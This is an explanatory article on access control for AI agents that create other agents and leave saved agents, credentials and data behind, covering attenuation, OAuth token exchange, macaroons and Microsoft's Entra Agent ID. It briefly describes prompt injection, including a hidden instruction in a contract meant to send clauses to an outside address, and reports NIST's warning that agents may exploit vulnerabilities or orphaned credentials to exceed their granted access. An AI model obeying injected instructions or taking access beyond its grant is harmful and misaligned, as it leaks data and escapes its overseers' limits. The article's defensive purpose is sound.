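# Access control, data governance and security when AI agents create other agents and write to shared data

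## What it means for agents to create agents and data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as produce text. Many agents can create other agents. Agents also write files, fill database tables, set up scheduled jobs and obtain passwords, and much of this remains after the task ends. All of this falls under access control, the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what.

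Organisations built their access control around two kinds of user: people, who stay for years, and services, which are programs that an administrator sets up once and leaves running for months. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that agents fit neither pattern. An agent may exist for a single task, and a model chooses its actions while it runs. Any person or agent that can call an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, can create a new agent.

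The argument that creating more agents adds no access risk relies heavily on assumptions about how agents are created, what access they hold and when they stop. The argument is that if no agent ever holds more permission than the agent that created it, a hundred agents can reach nothing that the first could not reach alone. An organisation could then vet the first agent and ignore its descendants.

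### An agent, its tools and its credentials

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program called a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes this as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. A tool can be a web search, a shell command, a database query or an outgoing email. Agents usually start other agents through a tool as well.

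Many of the systems behind these tools require a credential (a password, key or token), which the harness presents on the agent's behalf. The system then makes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, just as an employee's badge may open the front door but not the payroll office.

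The scope of a credential is the set of actions and data that it permits. Least privilege is the rule that the scope should cover only what the task needs. In *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl*, a briefing for security managers, Microsoft applies the rule to agents and asks that each one have its own identity and defined permissions. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary services. An engineer can read a service's code, list every call it will make, and permit only those. Nobody can list an agent's calls in advance, because the model chooses them as it runs. Whoever sets the scope therefore has to guess what the task will need, and tends to allow too much.

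Many credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. The server checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, but not who is using it. If a parent agent copies its token into a child's instructions, the server cannot tell from the token whether a request comes from the parent, the child, or a stranger who found the token in a log file.

Prompt injection does not require a stolen token. A model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put a command in a web page, an email or a supplier's brochure, and an agent that opens the document may treat the command as an instruction. The agent then acts with its own valid credentials, so authentication and authorization both succeed.

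### A purchasing manager and four agents

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent, P, to compare the company's suppliers. P splits the work between two child agents, C1 and C2. C1 reads the confidential invoices to find out what each supplier has charged. C2 looks up current prices. Prices go out of date, so C2 saves a new agent, D, to refresh them every night. All four agents write to one shared database table, supplier_scores.

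P is the parent agent of C1 and C2, and C2 is the parent of D. Each step is a delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and permission to act on its behalf. The manager took part only in the first step, by sending one request to P, and may never learn that the other three agents existed.

### Temporary children and saved agents

C1 and D came into being in quite different ways, although engineers speak of "creating an agent" in both cases.

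C1 is a temporary child agent, known as a subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When a side task would fill the main conversation with search results or logs, Claude, the model behind the tool, can start a subagent with its own instructions and context window. The subagent returns only a summary to the main conversation. It works within a single session and can start subagents of its own, up to a depth limit.

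D is a saved agent, meaning its definition is stored and can run again after the task that produced it has ended. In Claude Code, the definition is a short text file with a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, a list of permitted tools and a choice of model. A user can write the file or ask Claude to write it. If it is saved in the user's personal agents folder, the agent is available in every project on that machine. Claude Code normally detects a new file within a few seconds, and Claude can then use the agent the next time it delegates work. Claude reads the descriptions of saved agents to decide when to delegate to them, so an agent created for last month's task may run today even if nobody asks for it by name.

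A saved subagent in Claude Code is a definition that can be run many times, and each run is as brief as C1's. Some memory can carry over between runs if the definition enables it. Claude Code then gives the agent a persistent folder for notes and, at the beginning of each run, loads the start of its main notes file into the model's context, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. D in the supplier example runs on a schedule and doesn't even need a session with a person in it.

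Cai and colleagues write the act of creation down formally. Let A be the set of agents in a system, E the set of parent-child links, and κ(a) the set of capabilities that agent a holds. If κ(a) contains the capability *spawn*, then a may create a new agent b, which changes the system as follows:

A ← A ∪ {b},  E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

The new agent starts with a role, its own capability set, a rule for how much of the parent's memory it receives, and a lifespan that is either "one-time" or "persistent". Because each child has exactly one parent, the links form a tree with the main agent at its root.

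This definition covers both lifespans with a single capability, so an agent with the right to start a helper for five minutes also has the right to start one that stays. *L3M* (2026), a design for a harness whose agents can extend themselves, separates the two by dividing the right to spawn into three levels (off, drive and persist). A parent at the drive level may start only children that the harness retires as soon as the call that started them returns. In the supplier comparison, C1 could do its work with spawning off, but C2 would need the persist level to save D. That requirement would have given somebody a reason to ask, before any agent ran, whether comparing suppliers calls for a program that runs every night.

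That seems the better design, though it governs only what the harness recognises as an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents that can run code can also write new functions, change their own prompts and build lasting tools while they work. An agent without the right to save agents might still write a script that calls a language model, and schedule it through the operating system to run at midnight. That script would do D's job without being called an agent. A limit on spawning therefore has to come with limits on code execution and scheduling, or it will mostly restrain agents that use the harness to create other agents.

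### What agents leave behind

A saved agent is one kind of artifact, the general word for anything an agent creates that outlasts its run. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on lasting state in agents and includes much more than memory: lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, audit records, shared workspaces, conditions that trigger later action, and outside commitments such as a half-finished purchase. It also grades each stored item by how directly it leads to action, from mere evidence to what it calls an executable commitment.

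For questions of access a coarser sorting will do, according to what the artifact can bring about if everyone leaves it alone.

| What the artifact does | Typical artifacts | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by itself | Scheduled jobs, saved agents with a trigger | D and its nightly schedule |
| Grants access | Passwords, keys, tokens | The credential D uses to reach the database |
| Informs | Files, tables, notes, memory entries | supplier_scores |

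A scheduled job is the clearest example in the first row because it runs at its set time whether or not anyone still wants the result. A saved agent belongs there only once something can trigger it, whether a clock, an incoming message or another agent that picks it from a list. Until then it is just a text file, but it can still become a risk because a trigger can arrive long after the person who reviewed the file has stopped thinking about it.

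The risk from a credential depends on who can obtain it and when. Ding and colleagues describe a cached credential that still opens a system long after the user meant the access to lapse. An agent that creates a database will often create a login for it too, and that login may end up in a configuration file that other agents can read.

Tables and notes can also cause problems, because agents act on what they read. A row in supplier_scores cannot run or open anything, but other agents will read it. In another of the survey's examples, a stored preference can fix the settings of a later tool call unnoticed. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher, and a note can carry an injected instruction. "Informs" therefore describes the artifact only in isolation, and an auditor who looks only at the first two rows of the table will miss part of the problem.

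The rows also combine. D would be useless without its credential and would have nothing to do without the table. Together they form a small system that logs in, reads, decides and writes every night, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. Researchers have paid this too little attention. Ding and colleagues found that the works they surveyed deal more with how agents accumulate and retrieve stored material than with how anyone governs it, repairs it or gives it up.

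### How many agents, and how much data

Four agents and one table are easy to follow on a whiteboard. The numbers grow quickly if children have children. Take one agent that starts five children, each of which starts five more, and let this go on for three levels:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents

If each of the 156 agents leaves 20 artifacts, the task ends with 3,120 artifacts, which a person would need 52 hours to look through at one minute each. A fourth level would bring the totals to 781 agents and 15,620 artifacts. The shape of the tree matters as much as its size, because 125 of the 156 agents, or about 80%, are on the bottom level, three steps away from the only agent the user spoke to.

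Real systems limit this growth. Claude Code has its depth limit, and in *L3M* each child runs on an allowance, or "fuel", lent by its parent, which cannot lend more than it has left. The figures of 156 and 3,120 show how the multiplication works and are not estimates of what a typical task produces.

Measured figures are scarce for agents but better for databases. In June 2026 Databricks (2026), a company that sells data and AI software, announced that its Lakebase service was handling 12 million database launches a day. The company did not define a launch or say what share agents were responsible for. The number may well include restarts, because Lakebase keeps a database's stored data separate from its compute, the process that answers queries, and shuts the compute down when idle. If a launch means starting the compute, one database could count several times in a day.

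*Lakebase* (Dange, Dragus and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's engineers, comes closer to showing who creates the databases. It reports that the service "creates and manages" more than 10 million databases daily, a figure that still combines new databases with existing ones, and that agents create roughly four times as many as human users do. Agents would then account for about 80% of the databases created.

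Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports the same percentage. On Neon, a database service that Databricks acquired, agents created 0.1% of new databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025. For branches, which are separate working copies of a database, the share rose from 0.1% to 97%. The report's key findings present the 80% figure as applying to databases in general, but the data cannot support that because they come from one service, whose owner has an interest in selling databases to people who use agents. The data are still striking evidence of how fast the use of agents to create databases can spread among such a service's customers.

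Most of these databases see very little use. *How agentic software development will change databases*, by Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin, reports that the compute runs for less than ten seconds for about half of the applications that agents build on Lakebase. The stored data stays until someone deletes it, and there is little financial pressure to do so because an idle database costs close to nothing to keep. The average project has about ten branches, but some tasks could create many more. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method in which an agent tries many possible sequences of changes, each in its own copy, and a single task can generate thousands of branches that last from milliseconds to minutes. This is a test workload, not a count from a company's servers.

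None of these figures shows how many agents were created by other agents. The broadest survey figure, from Microsoft, counts companies rather than agents. It found that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents that staff built with low-code or no-code tools, often without central oversight. Microsoft advises security managers to begin with an inventory of how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can reach. If someone had asked the purchasing manager on the morning after the supplier comparison how many agents existed, the manager would probably have answered "one", meaning P. By then P, C1 and C2 had finished, and only D was still due to run.

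## Identity and ownership of agents made by agents

The company's computer systems might count the agents no more accurately than the purchasing manager did. If P, C1, C2 and D all worked under the manager's login, the logs would attribute all their actions to the manager and show no agents. The argument that more agents add no access risk depends on comparing each child with its parent, which nobody can do without telling the two apart.

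### What counts as an agent's identity

An agent identity is an entry in an organisation's directory that represents exactly one agent. Administrators attach permissions to the entry, and other systems log its identifier when the agent acts. A registry is the collection of these entries, ideally with a note of each agent's purpose and who is responsible for it. An agent keeps its identity when its credentials change, so the company can replace its key every week without creating a new entry.

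An agent's identity is different from that of the user it works for, though people easily confuse the two. In the supplier example, the manager is the user behind all four agents, so the manager's name cannot distinguish them. An agent can also have more than one user. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes agents that run for minutes and act for several parties within a single task.

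The machine or process an agent runs on does not identify it either. P, C1 and C2 may run inside a single process, and D may run on a different server every night. SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to running software, can establish that a request came from the company's agent program, but three agents inside that program would look the same. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "supplier data editor", that any number of people and agents may hold. If a row disappears from supplier_scores, the role shows only who could have deleted it.

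Deciding what counts as one agent is harder. D is a stored definition that runs every night, so it could have one permanent identity or a new one for each run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked industry whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A saved agent should probably have a lasting entry that holds its permissions and its owner's name, plus a number for each run, so that an investigator can tell which run made a mistake.

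### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

An organisation can let its agents log in under a person's name, a shared account or their own names. The choice determines what an administrator can see and what they can switch off.

| Design | Who appears in the database log | What an administrator can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Agents borrow the manager's login | The manager, for everything | The manager's account, along with the manager's own work |
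| Agents share a service account | The service account, for everything | Every agent on the account at once |
| Each agent has its own identity | P, C1, C2 or D | One agent |

Letting an agent use the manager's login is common because it takes no preparation. The agent runs on the manager's computer and can open whatever the manager can, including mail and files unrelated to suppliers. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. If a row is deleted, the manager could falsely blame the agent, or could be innocent and unable to prove it.

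An accidental benefit of the borrowed login is that when the manager leaves and the IT department closes the account, anything that depends on it stops. D would fail the following night. But if C2 has given D its own long-lived key, that key may keep working after the account closes.

A service account is an account for software instead of a person. If all four agents share one, its scope has to cover everything that any of them needs:

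scope(account) ⊇ needs(P) ∪ needs(C1) ∪ needs(C2) ∪ needs(D)

C1 needs the confidential invoices, so D can read them too, every night, although its job is to look up current prices. All four hold the same permissions, which satisfies the rule that no child may hold more permission than its parent, but D still has access that it should never have had. The account is also hard to close because other purchasing software may depend on it, and the manager's resignation does not affect it.

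With separate identities, an administrator can limit D to looking up prices and writing to one table, and can disable D alone if it misbehaves. The record can still name the manager. When an agent works for a signed-in user, Microsoft's system can issue a token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. NIST favours this general approach, in which each agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Separate identities require more bookkeeping. The tree of 156 agents in the earlier calculation would need 156 entries, most of them for agents that finish within minutes.

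### Who owns D after the manager leaves

"Owner" can mean the person who is allowed to change an agent or the person accountable for it. Microsoft's directory separates these roles. An owner administers the agent's entry, while Microsoft defines a sponsor as the human user or group accountable for the agent, whom others can contact after a security incident.

While the manager is still at the company, they are the obvious sponsor of D, because the chain from D to C2 to P ends with their request. But the manager never asked for D and may not know it exists. After the manager leaves, a successor takes over the job without being told about D. C2 created D, but C2 has finished running, and software cannot be held responsible anyway. The IT department can switch D off but cannot judge whether anyone still needs the prices.

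The purchasing department should own D, and this should be recorded when C2 saves D. A group can remain the owner after one member resigns, though each member may assume that somebody else is paying attention. Microsoft advises companies to give every agent a human sponsor who reviews its permissions, confirms that it is still needed and oversees changes to it. Microsoft's technical documentation is less strict, stating that an agent identity *can* have a sponsor.

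A stricter system would ask the manager to approve every new agent. That would probably fail because of what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which users who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. It would be better to require approval only for agents that will outlast the task. The manager would then have received a request about D but not about C1 or C2.

If nobody takes responsibility for D, it becomes an orphaned agent, a saved agent that still has access but no person responsible for it. Most organisations manage staff accounts through a "joiner-mover-leaver" process, in which the personnel department reports when someone arrives, changes jobs or leaves, and the IT department adjusts their access. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, points out that software creates agents and people can copy them without involving the personnel department. When the manager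 resigns, the process closes the manager's account, but it has no record of D, which has its own identity and runs that night as usual.

An agent can also be orphaned without a resignation, for example if the manager moves to another department, or if a colleague copies D for a different project and leaves the old sponsor's name on the copy. A separate identity is the best of the three designs in other respects, but it makes orphaned agents more likely because the agent no longer depends on a person's account. An organisation that adopts separate identities therefore also has to keep track of sponsors.

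Many organisations try to catch forgotten access with periodic reviews, in which someone lists all accounts every few months and asks the responsible people whether each is still needed. This can work for D if its sponsor is still there to reply. It works very badly for agents like C1. Suppose that a review takes a snapshot of the directory every 90 days, which is 129,600 minutes, and that an agent's entry exists for ten minutes. The chance that the snapshot catches it is

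10 / 129,600 ≈ 0.008%

If the company runs 1,000 such agents between reviews, the expected number in the snapshot is about 0.08, so most reviews would find none of them. An agent that no longer exists may still need review, since C2 was just as brief and left D behind. A reviewer who finds D and wants to know why it exists will need a record made while C2 was running.

### How Entra gives an agent an identity

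Microsoft's Entra ID is a directory service where organisations keep accounts for their staff and programs. Each organisation has its own separate part of the directory, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID extends the service to agents. If the company used it for the supplier comparison, D would get its identity as follows.

1. Somebody adds a *blueprint*, a template for one kind of agent, here "price refresher". A developer can do this by hand, and Microsoft has the developer set an owner and a sponsor at that point. Other routes need less deliberation. A blueprint arrives automatically when a company enables Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, or when an employee agrees to use another company's agent.
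2. The tenant gets a *blueprint principal*, an entry that represents the blueprint there. Entra automatically gives it permission to create agent identities.
3. The service that runs C2 uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain an access token, and sends a request to create an identity for D.
4. Entra creates the identity, with a unique identifier and a link to the blueprint, and adds an entry to the audit log.
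5. An administrator approves permissions for D alone or for the blueprint. If the administrator has marked permissions on the blueprint as inheritable, D receives them automatically.
6. When D runs, the service uses the blueprint's credentials again, this time to obtain a token in D's name.

An administrator can then disable D or the blueprint. According to Microsoft, disabling the blueprint prevents every agent identity made from it from authenticating. In Microsoft's example, different sales teams deploy a "Sales Assistant Agent", each with a separate identity, and an administrator can stop all of these agents by disabling their shared blueprint.

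In the fifth step, D gets its permissions from the blueprint and from an administrator's approval, and no step compares them with those of its parent, C2. An administrator could give D more access than C2 ever had, perhaps with good reason, and the directory would treat this as normal. Microsoft's log records the blueprint principal as the creator of each new identity, so the entry for D would point to the template. It would not show that C2 made the request, so developers would need to record that elsewhere.

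According to Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China, administrators cannot revoke a blueprint principal's permission to create identities. They can only disable the principal or remove it from the tenant. Each principal can create at most 250 identities. Creating a tree of 156 agents once would stay within that limit, but creating it again would exceed the limit if it counts every identity ever created. The system seems better suited to lasting agents like D than to giving every temporary child its own identity.

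D has a separate identity in the log and in the list of permissions, but it has no credentials of its own. All agents from one blueprint rely on the blueprint's credentials. Compass Security (2026) warns that a thief who obtains those credentials may be able to affect every agent identity under the blueprint. Datadog Security Labs similarly finds that one compromised blueprint can expose more identities than one compromised application in Entra's older design. Keeping the credentials in one place creates both the central switch and this weakness. It is probably still better than leaving a key with each of 250 agents, provided that the company guards the blueprint's credentials accordingly.

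Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw in the administration of these identities that the security company found in February 2026. Microsoft had introduced a role, Agent ID Administrator, for people who manage only agents. But someone with this role could become the owner of almost any *service principal*, the kind of entry under which ordinary programs log in to a tenant, then add a credential and log in as that program. In a demonstration, a test user with the agent role took over a program that held the Global Administrator role.

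Silverfort thinks the cause was that Microsoft built agent identities as a special type of service principal. A permission to change the owners of agents also allowed changes to the owners of other programs. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and finished distributing a fix by April 9. Few of Silverfort's customers used the role, and an attacker would first have needed an account that held it. Still, the case shows that a registry can become a way to gain access, and that limits on each agent do not protect against a mistake in the system that manages them.

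### How many agents nobody has registered

Good counts of unregistered agents are hard to find. Silverfort examined its customers' tenants and found that slightly more than half used agent identities, and that almost half of those had over 100. The company did not state how many tenants it examined, and its sample includes only organizations that chose to buy identity security. More importantly, its figures cover only registered agents. Microsoft's figure for the Fortune 500 includes unregistered agents, but the company does not estimate their share.

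Most of the companies that publish figures and warnings on this subject sell identity products, including Microsoft, Silverfort and Cisco. Cisco sponsored VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which reports that many companies now plan for several times as many non-human identities as human ones. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) puts the number of agents "in the thousands" and draws on an event held by SailPoint, another seller. These companies have an interest in defining agents broadly and counting few of them as managed.

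A company can count its own unregistered agents by looking for agents that appear in other records, such as database logins, scheduled jobs and bills for language model calls, but not in its registry. Large organisations may find even this difficult. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents.

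### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, began its work on the subject in February 2026 with a paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper is mainly a list of questions about how to identify and authenticate an agent, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorization. It proposes adapting existing standards, including SPIFFE and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems.

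The project covers agents within an enterprise and, for now, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start, since a company has more control over its own agents. Given how D was created, a more serious omission is that none of the questions mentions an agent created by another agent. The questions concern the link between an agent and a human, which becomes hard to establish when there are several other agents between them.

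The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the paper with the August post on bad habits and, in October, with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI", and offers a summary of the responses. The project aims to produce a practice guide with a working example that organisations could copy. It is still collecting comments on a rolling basis, so a company that deploys agents today has to assemble its own design from the older standards.

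### Whether the risk is new

Some security specialists think the attention to agents is misplaced. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The argument has considerable merit. Employees shared passwords long before they used agents, and administrators have always found scheduled jobs whose owners left years ago. NIST also considers many of the problems to be ones that identity management has faced for decades. On this view, a company that removes excess permissions from its staff and service accounts has already done most of what is needed to secure its agents.

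The usual reply is that agents are too fast and too numerous for the old remedies. Matt Caulfield, a vice-president at Cisco, told VentureBeat, "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes." Mark McClain, the head of SailPoint, similarly argued, according to SC Media, that traditional administration is too slow and that systems must check agents' actions as they happen. Both men have products to sell, but the timing of access reviews supports their argument. A review every 90 days can work for accounts that last for years, but it will miss nearly all accounts that last ten minutes, even if the same mistakes lie behind both.

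Agents also behave differently from old, forgotten scripts. A script repeats the same query every night, and any excess permission it holds may lie unused until an attacker finds it, whereas D's model chooses what to do on each run. NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal may exploit a vulnerability or use an orphaned credential to get more access than it was given. An employee who is refused access to the invoices will usually ask a colleague or give up, but an agent may try every other route it can find.

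Cosgrove is therefore right about where most of the excess access comes from, but existing controls will not necessarily contain it. Inheritance limits what D can reach when C2 creates it, but not how long D keeps that access, which P needed only for the length of one comparison.

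## Passing permission from a parent agent to a child agent

The argument that adding agents adds no access risk rests on four premises:

1. Each child's permissions are a subset of its parent's.
2. Those permissions express the limits that the user set.
3. Actions that are each allowed are also safe in combination.
4. When a permission ends, its effects end.

If all four premises are true, vetting P is enough. But any of them can fail while the others hold. The manager's limits may weaken as one agent restates the task to the next. An agent allowed to both read invoices and send email can leak the invoices. A row in supplier_scores remains after the login used to write it has expired. The first premise is the easiest to enforce, because software can compare two lists of permissions without understanding the task, but popular tools for building agents mostly don't do this.

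### What attenuation requires

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow its permission when passing it on, but may never widen it. The rule applies both to the child's scope and to the time at which its permission expires:

scope(child) = scope(parent) ∩ needs(task)

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The symbol ∩ stands for what two sets have in common, so the child gets a permission only if its parent holds it and the task requires it. Suppose the manager lets P read the invoices, look up prices and use the supplier_scores table until 5 p.m. When C2 writes D's definition, it asks for both the invoices and the prices so that D can flag increases.

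| Agent | Requested for the task | Held by the parent | Granted | Expires no later than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | invoices, prices, table | everything the manager can open | invoices, prices, table | 5 p.m. |
| C1 | invoices, table | invoices, prices, table | invoices, table | 5 p.m. |
| C2 | prices, table | invoices, prices, table | prices, table | 5 p.m. |
| D | invoices, prices, table | prices, table | prices, table | 5 p.m. |

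D does not get access to the invoices because C2 never had it. If P had created D itself, D would have had access, so the same agent with the same job can end up with different access depending on which agent created it. D's permission also expires at 5 p.m., hours before its first nightly run. Strict attenuation therefore prevents an agent like D from running after the task ends. If the company wants fresh prices every night, someone whose own authority lasts that long, such as the head of purchasing, has to grant D permission separately, and will therefore know that D exists.

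Other definitions cover more than scope and time. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a grant that lists a purpose, the kinds of data an agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's, its three lists must be subsets of the parent's, and its remaining depth must be smaller, so every chain ends. In the paper's example, an agent summarising a confidential contract hands the formatting to a helper, which may send the result only to the user. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the contract to send certain clauses to an outside web address, but the system blocks this because the address is not on the helper's list. The prototype has no expiry times, so D would keep its permission until somebody revoked it.

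*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a list of forbidden combinations of actions, which grows along the chain while the permissions shrink. A child inherits all of its parent's prohibitions and cannot drop any. Muruaga also proves that the set of resources a compromised agent could damage never grows from one agent to the next. The proof requires that scope shrink and that any damage budget the parent has already used count against the child's. If the limit is 1.0 and the parent has used 0.6, the child has at most 0.4 left.

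The proof follows a single chain from parent to child, so it does not account for siblings. If P may make 100 price queries and gives each of five children a limit of 100, no child has a higher limit than P, but together they can make 500 queries. The subset rule limits which things a group of agents can reach, but not how often they can reach them. A parent therefore has to divide any countable allowance, such as money, emails or queries, among its children, as it does with the "fuel" in *L3M*.

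Software also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy if both are lists of table names, but it is harder to tell whether "export the monthly supplier report" is narrower than "read supplier_scores", since the report may draw on other tables. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that attenuation requires ordering scopes by their meaning, and that this ordering remains specific to each domain. Tran-Truong and colleagues avoid the problem for purposes by writing them like folder paths, so that "contract.summarize/format" falls within "contract.summarize", though somebody still has to choose paths that match the work.

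### Deciding what a task needs

Somebody has to work out what the task needs before the formula can be applied. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish between task scoping, which lists what an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report, and resource scoping, which lists the files, databases and services it may use. They recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can enforce such a list without interpreting language. For example, a user might write that an agent may use the folders for "projectAlpha" but none with financial data. A language model turns this into a formal rule that names the folders, and the user reviews the rule before it takes effect.

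The user's review is probably the weak point. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, that long policies are hard to check, and that prompt injection could cause the model to write a rule that allows too much. Rules that fit the task closely also tend to be longer, which gives the user more to read.

When several agents work together, South and colleagues suggest that each one pass on its limits in natural language. In their example, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or Alice approves it. This gives an auditor a precise record to read. But if Alice gives the approval, one language model is judging whether another has understood the limits, and an attacker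 who has hijacked Alice can make it approve too much access. Something other than Alice still needs to compare Bob's access with Alice's.

### How OAuth records a chain of delegation

OAuth 2.0 is the protocol that lets a user give an app access to, for example, their calendar. Once the user agrees, an authorization server issues the app an access token, which the app presents to the calendar service. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation takes a single step, from one client to one service. Neither assumption fits C1, which P started without asking anyone. Developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key.

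The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has an extension for longer chains. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation, in which a service cannot tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the token names both. With delegation, C1 could get access to the invoices as follows.

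1. P holds a token that names the manager as the subject and P as the actor.
2. The program that runs C1 sends this token to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies C1. It states which system C1 wants to use and can request a particular scope.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy.
4. The server issues a new token. The manager is still the subject, C1 is now the actor, and P appears inside C1's entry as an earlier actor.
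5. C1 presents the new token to the invoice system.

Each further exchange adds a layer, so a token for D could list D, then C2, then P. That record is useful, but under the standard the earlier actors are "informational only", and a service such as the invoice system must ignore them when deciding on access.

The standard also does not prevent the new token from permitting as much as the old one, or even more. A client can request a narrower scope, and Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope to reduce abuse, but the server's policy determines what the new token permits. Each service also defines its own scopes, so the server may be unable to determine which of two is narrower. Muruaga rightly distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the permissions passed along it.

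The time limit is just as loose. If a program needs access after the original credential has expired and no user is present, the server may issue a refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens. D is in that position, so a server could follow the standard and still give D lasting access, which strict attenuation would not allow. The old and new tokens also do not stay linked, so cancelling P's token does not cancel C1's by default.

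South and colleagues propose three tokens to strengthen the first step of the chain, where the manager delegates to P. The tokens build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that provides information about a user's identity. One token identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to the other two and carries the user's signature. A service could then verify that the manager had authorised P. South and colleagues concede that users might have to sign in repeatedly for different services, and that the identity provider could track which services each agent uses. The proposal is less helpful at the next step, where P delegates to C1 instead of the manager doing so.

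A later proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), does require every step to reduce the scope and every system to validate the whole chain. It would therefore determine whether D can read the invoices, but it only recommends a time limit, so it leaves open whether D should still be running next year.

### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

With Token Exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server whenever it delegates. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string from the message, but nobody can work out the key from the string.

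Suppose the database has a secret key K and issues P a macaroon with an identifier, id, and two caveats. The database calculates three values in turn:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "table = supplier_scores")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 17:00")

P receives the identifier, the caveats and only the last value, s₂. To restrict C2 to the price column, P uses s₂ as the key for the next calculation:

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "column = price")

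P adds the new caveat to the list and gives C2 the value s₃ in place of s₂. When C2 presents the macaroon, the database starts from K, repeats the four calculations and checks that it arrives at s₃. It also checks that the request satisfies every caveat. C2 can add another caveat for D in the same way. C2 would need s₂ to remove the restriction to the price column, and it cannot calculate s₂ from s₃.

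A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that the manager is still logged in. D would fail that check every night, which may be what the company wants.

However, checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with any permissions. If several databases are to accept the same macaroon, each needs K, and a break-in at one endangers the others. Asor (2026) raises this objection in *Agent Delegation Chain*, which proposes a new kind of agent token.

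Biscuit, a later format, solves this problem with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks, each of which can add restrictions. Each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. The holder also gets the private key that matches the last public key, so it can sign one more block. If the holder changes or removes an earlier block, verification fails. A service needs only the root public key to check the token, and it cannot create tokens with that key. Asor makes a milder complaint about Biscuit, that its format does not come from the IETF.

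According to Biscuit's documentation, its tokens are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions. Macaroons have the same weakness unless a caveat ties them to a particular user or machine.

Neither format requires P to add a restriction. P can pass its own token to C1 unchanged, which gives C1 exactly the same permissions as P. This still satisfies the first premise, because every set is a subset of itself. *AGENTCAP* (2026) addresses this with rules that state which types of agent may delegate to which. If the delegating agent sets no limit on the child's behaviour, the rule supplies a default one. A default seems wise, because a parent agent trying to finish a task has little reason to make its child agents' work harder.

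### Binding a token to its holder

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a standard way to stop a thief from using a stolen token.

1. The agent's program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a proof that it has signed with the private one.
2. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
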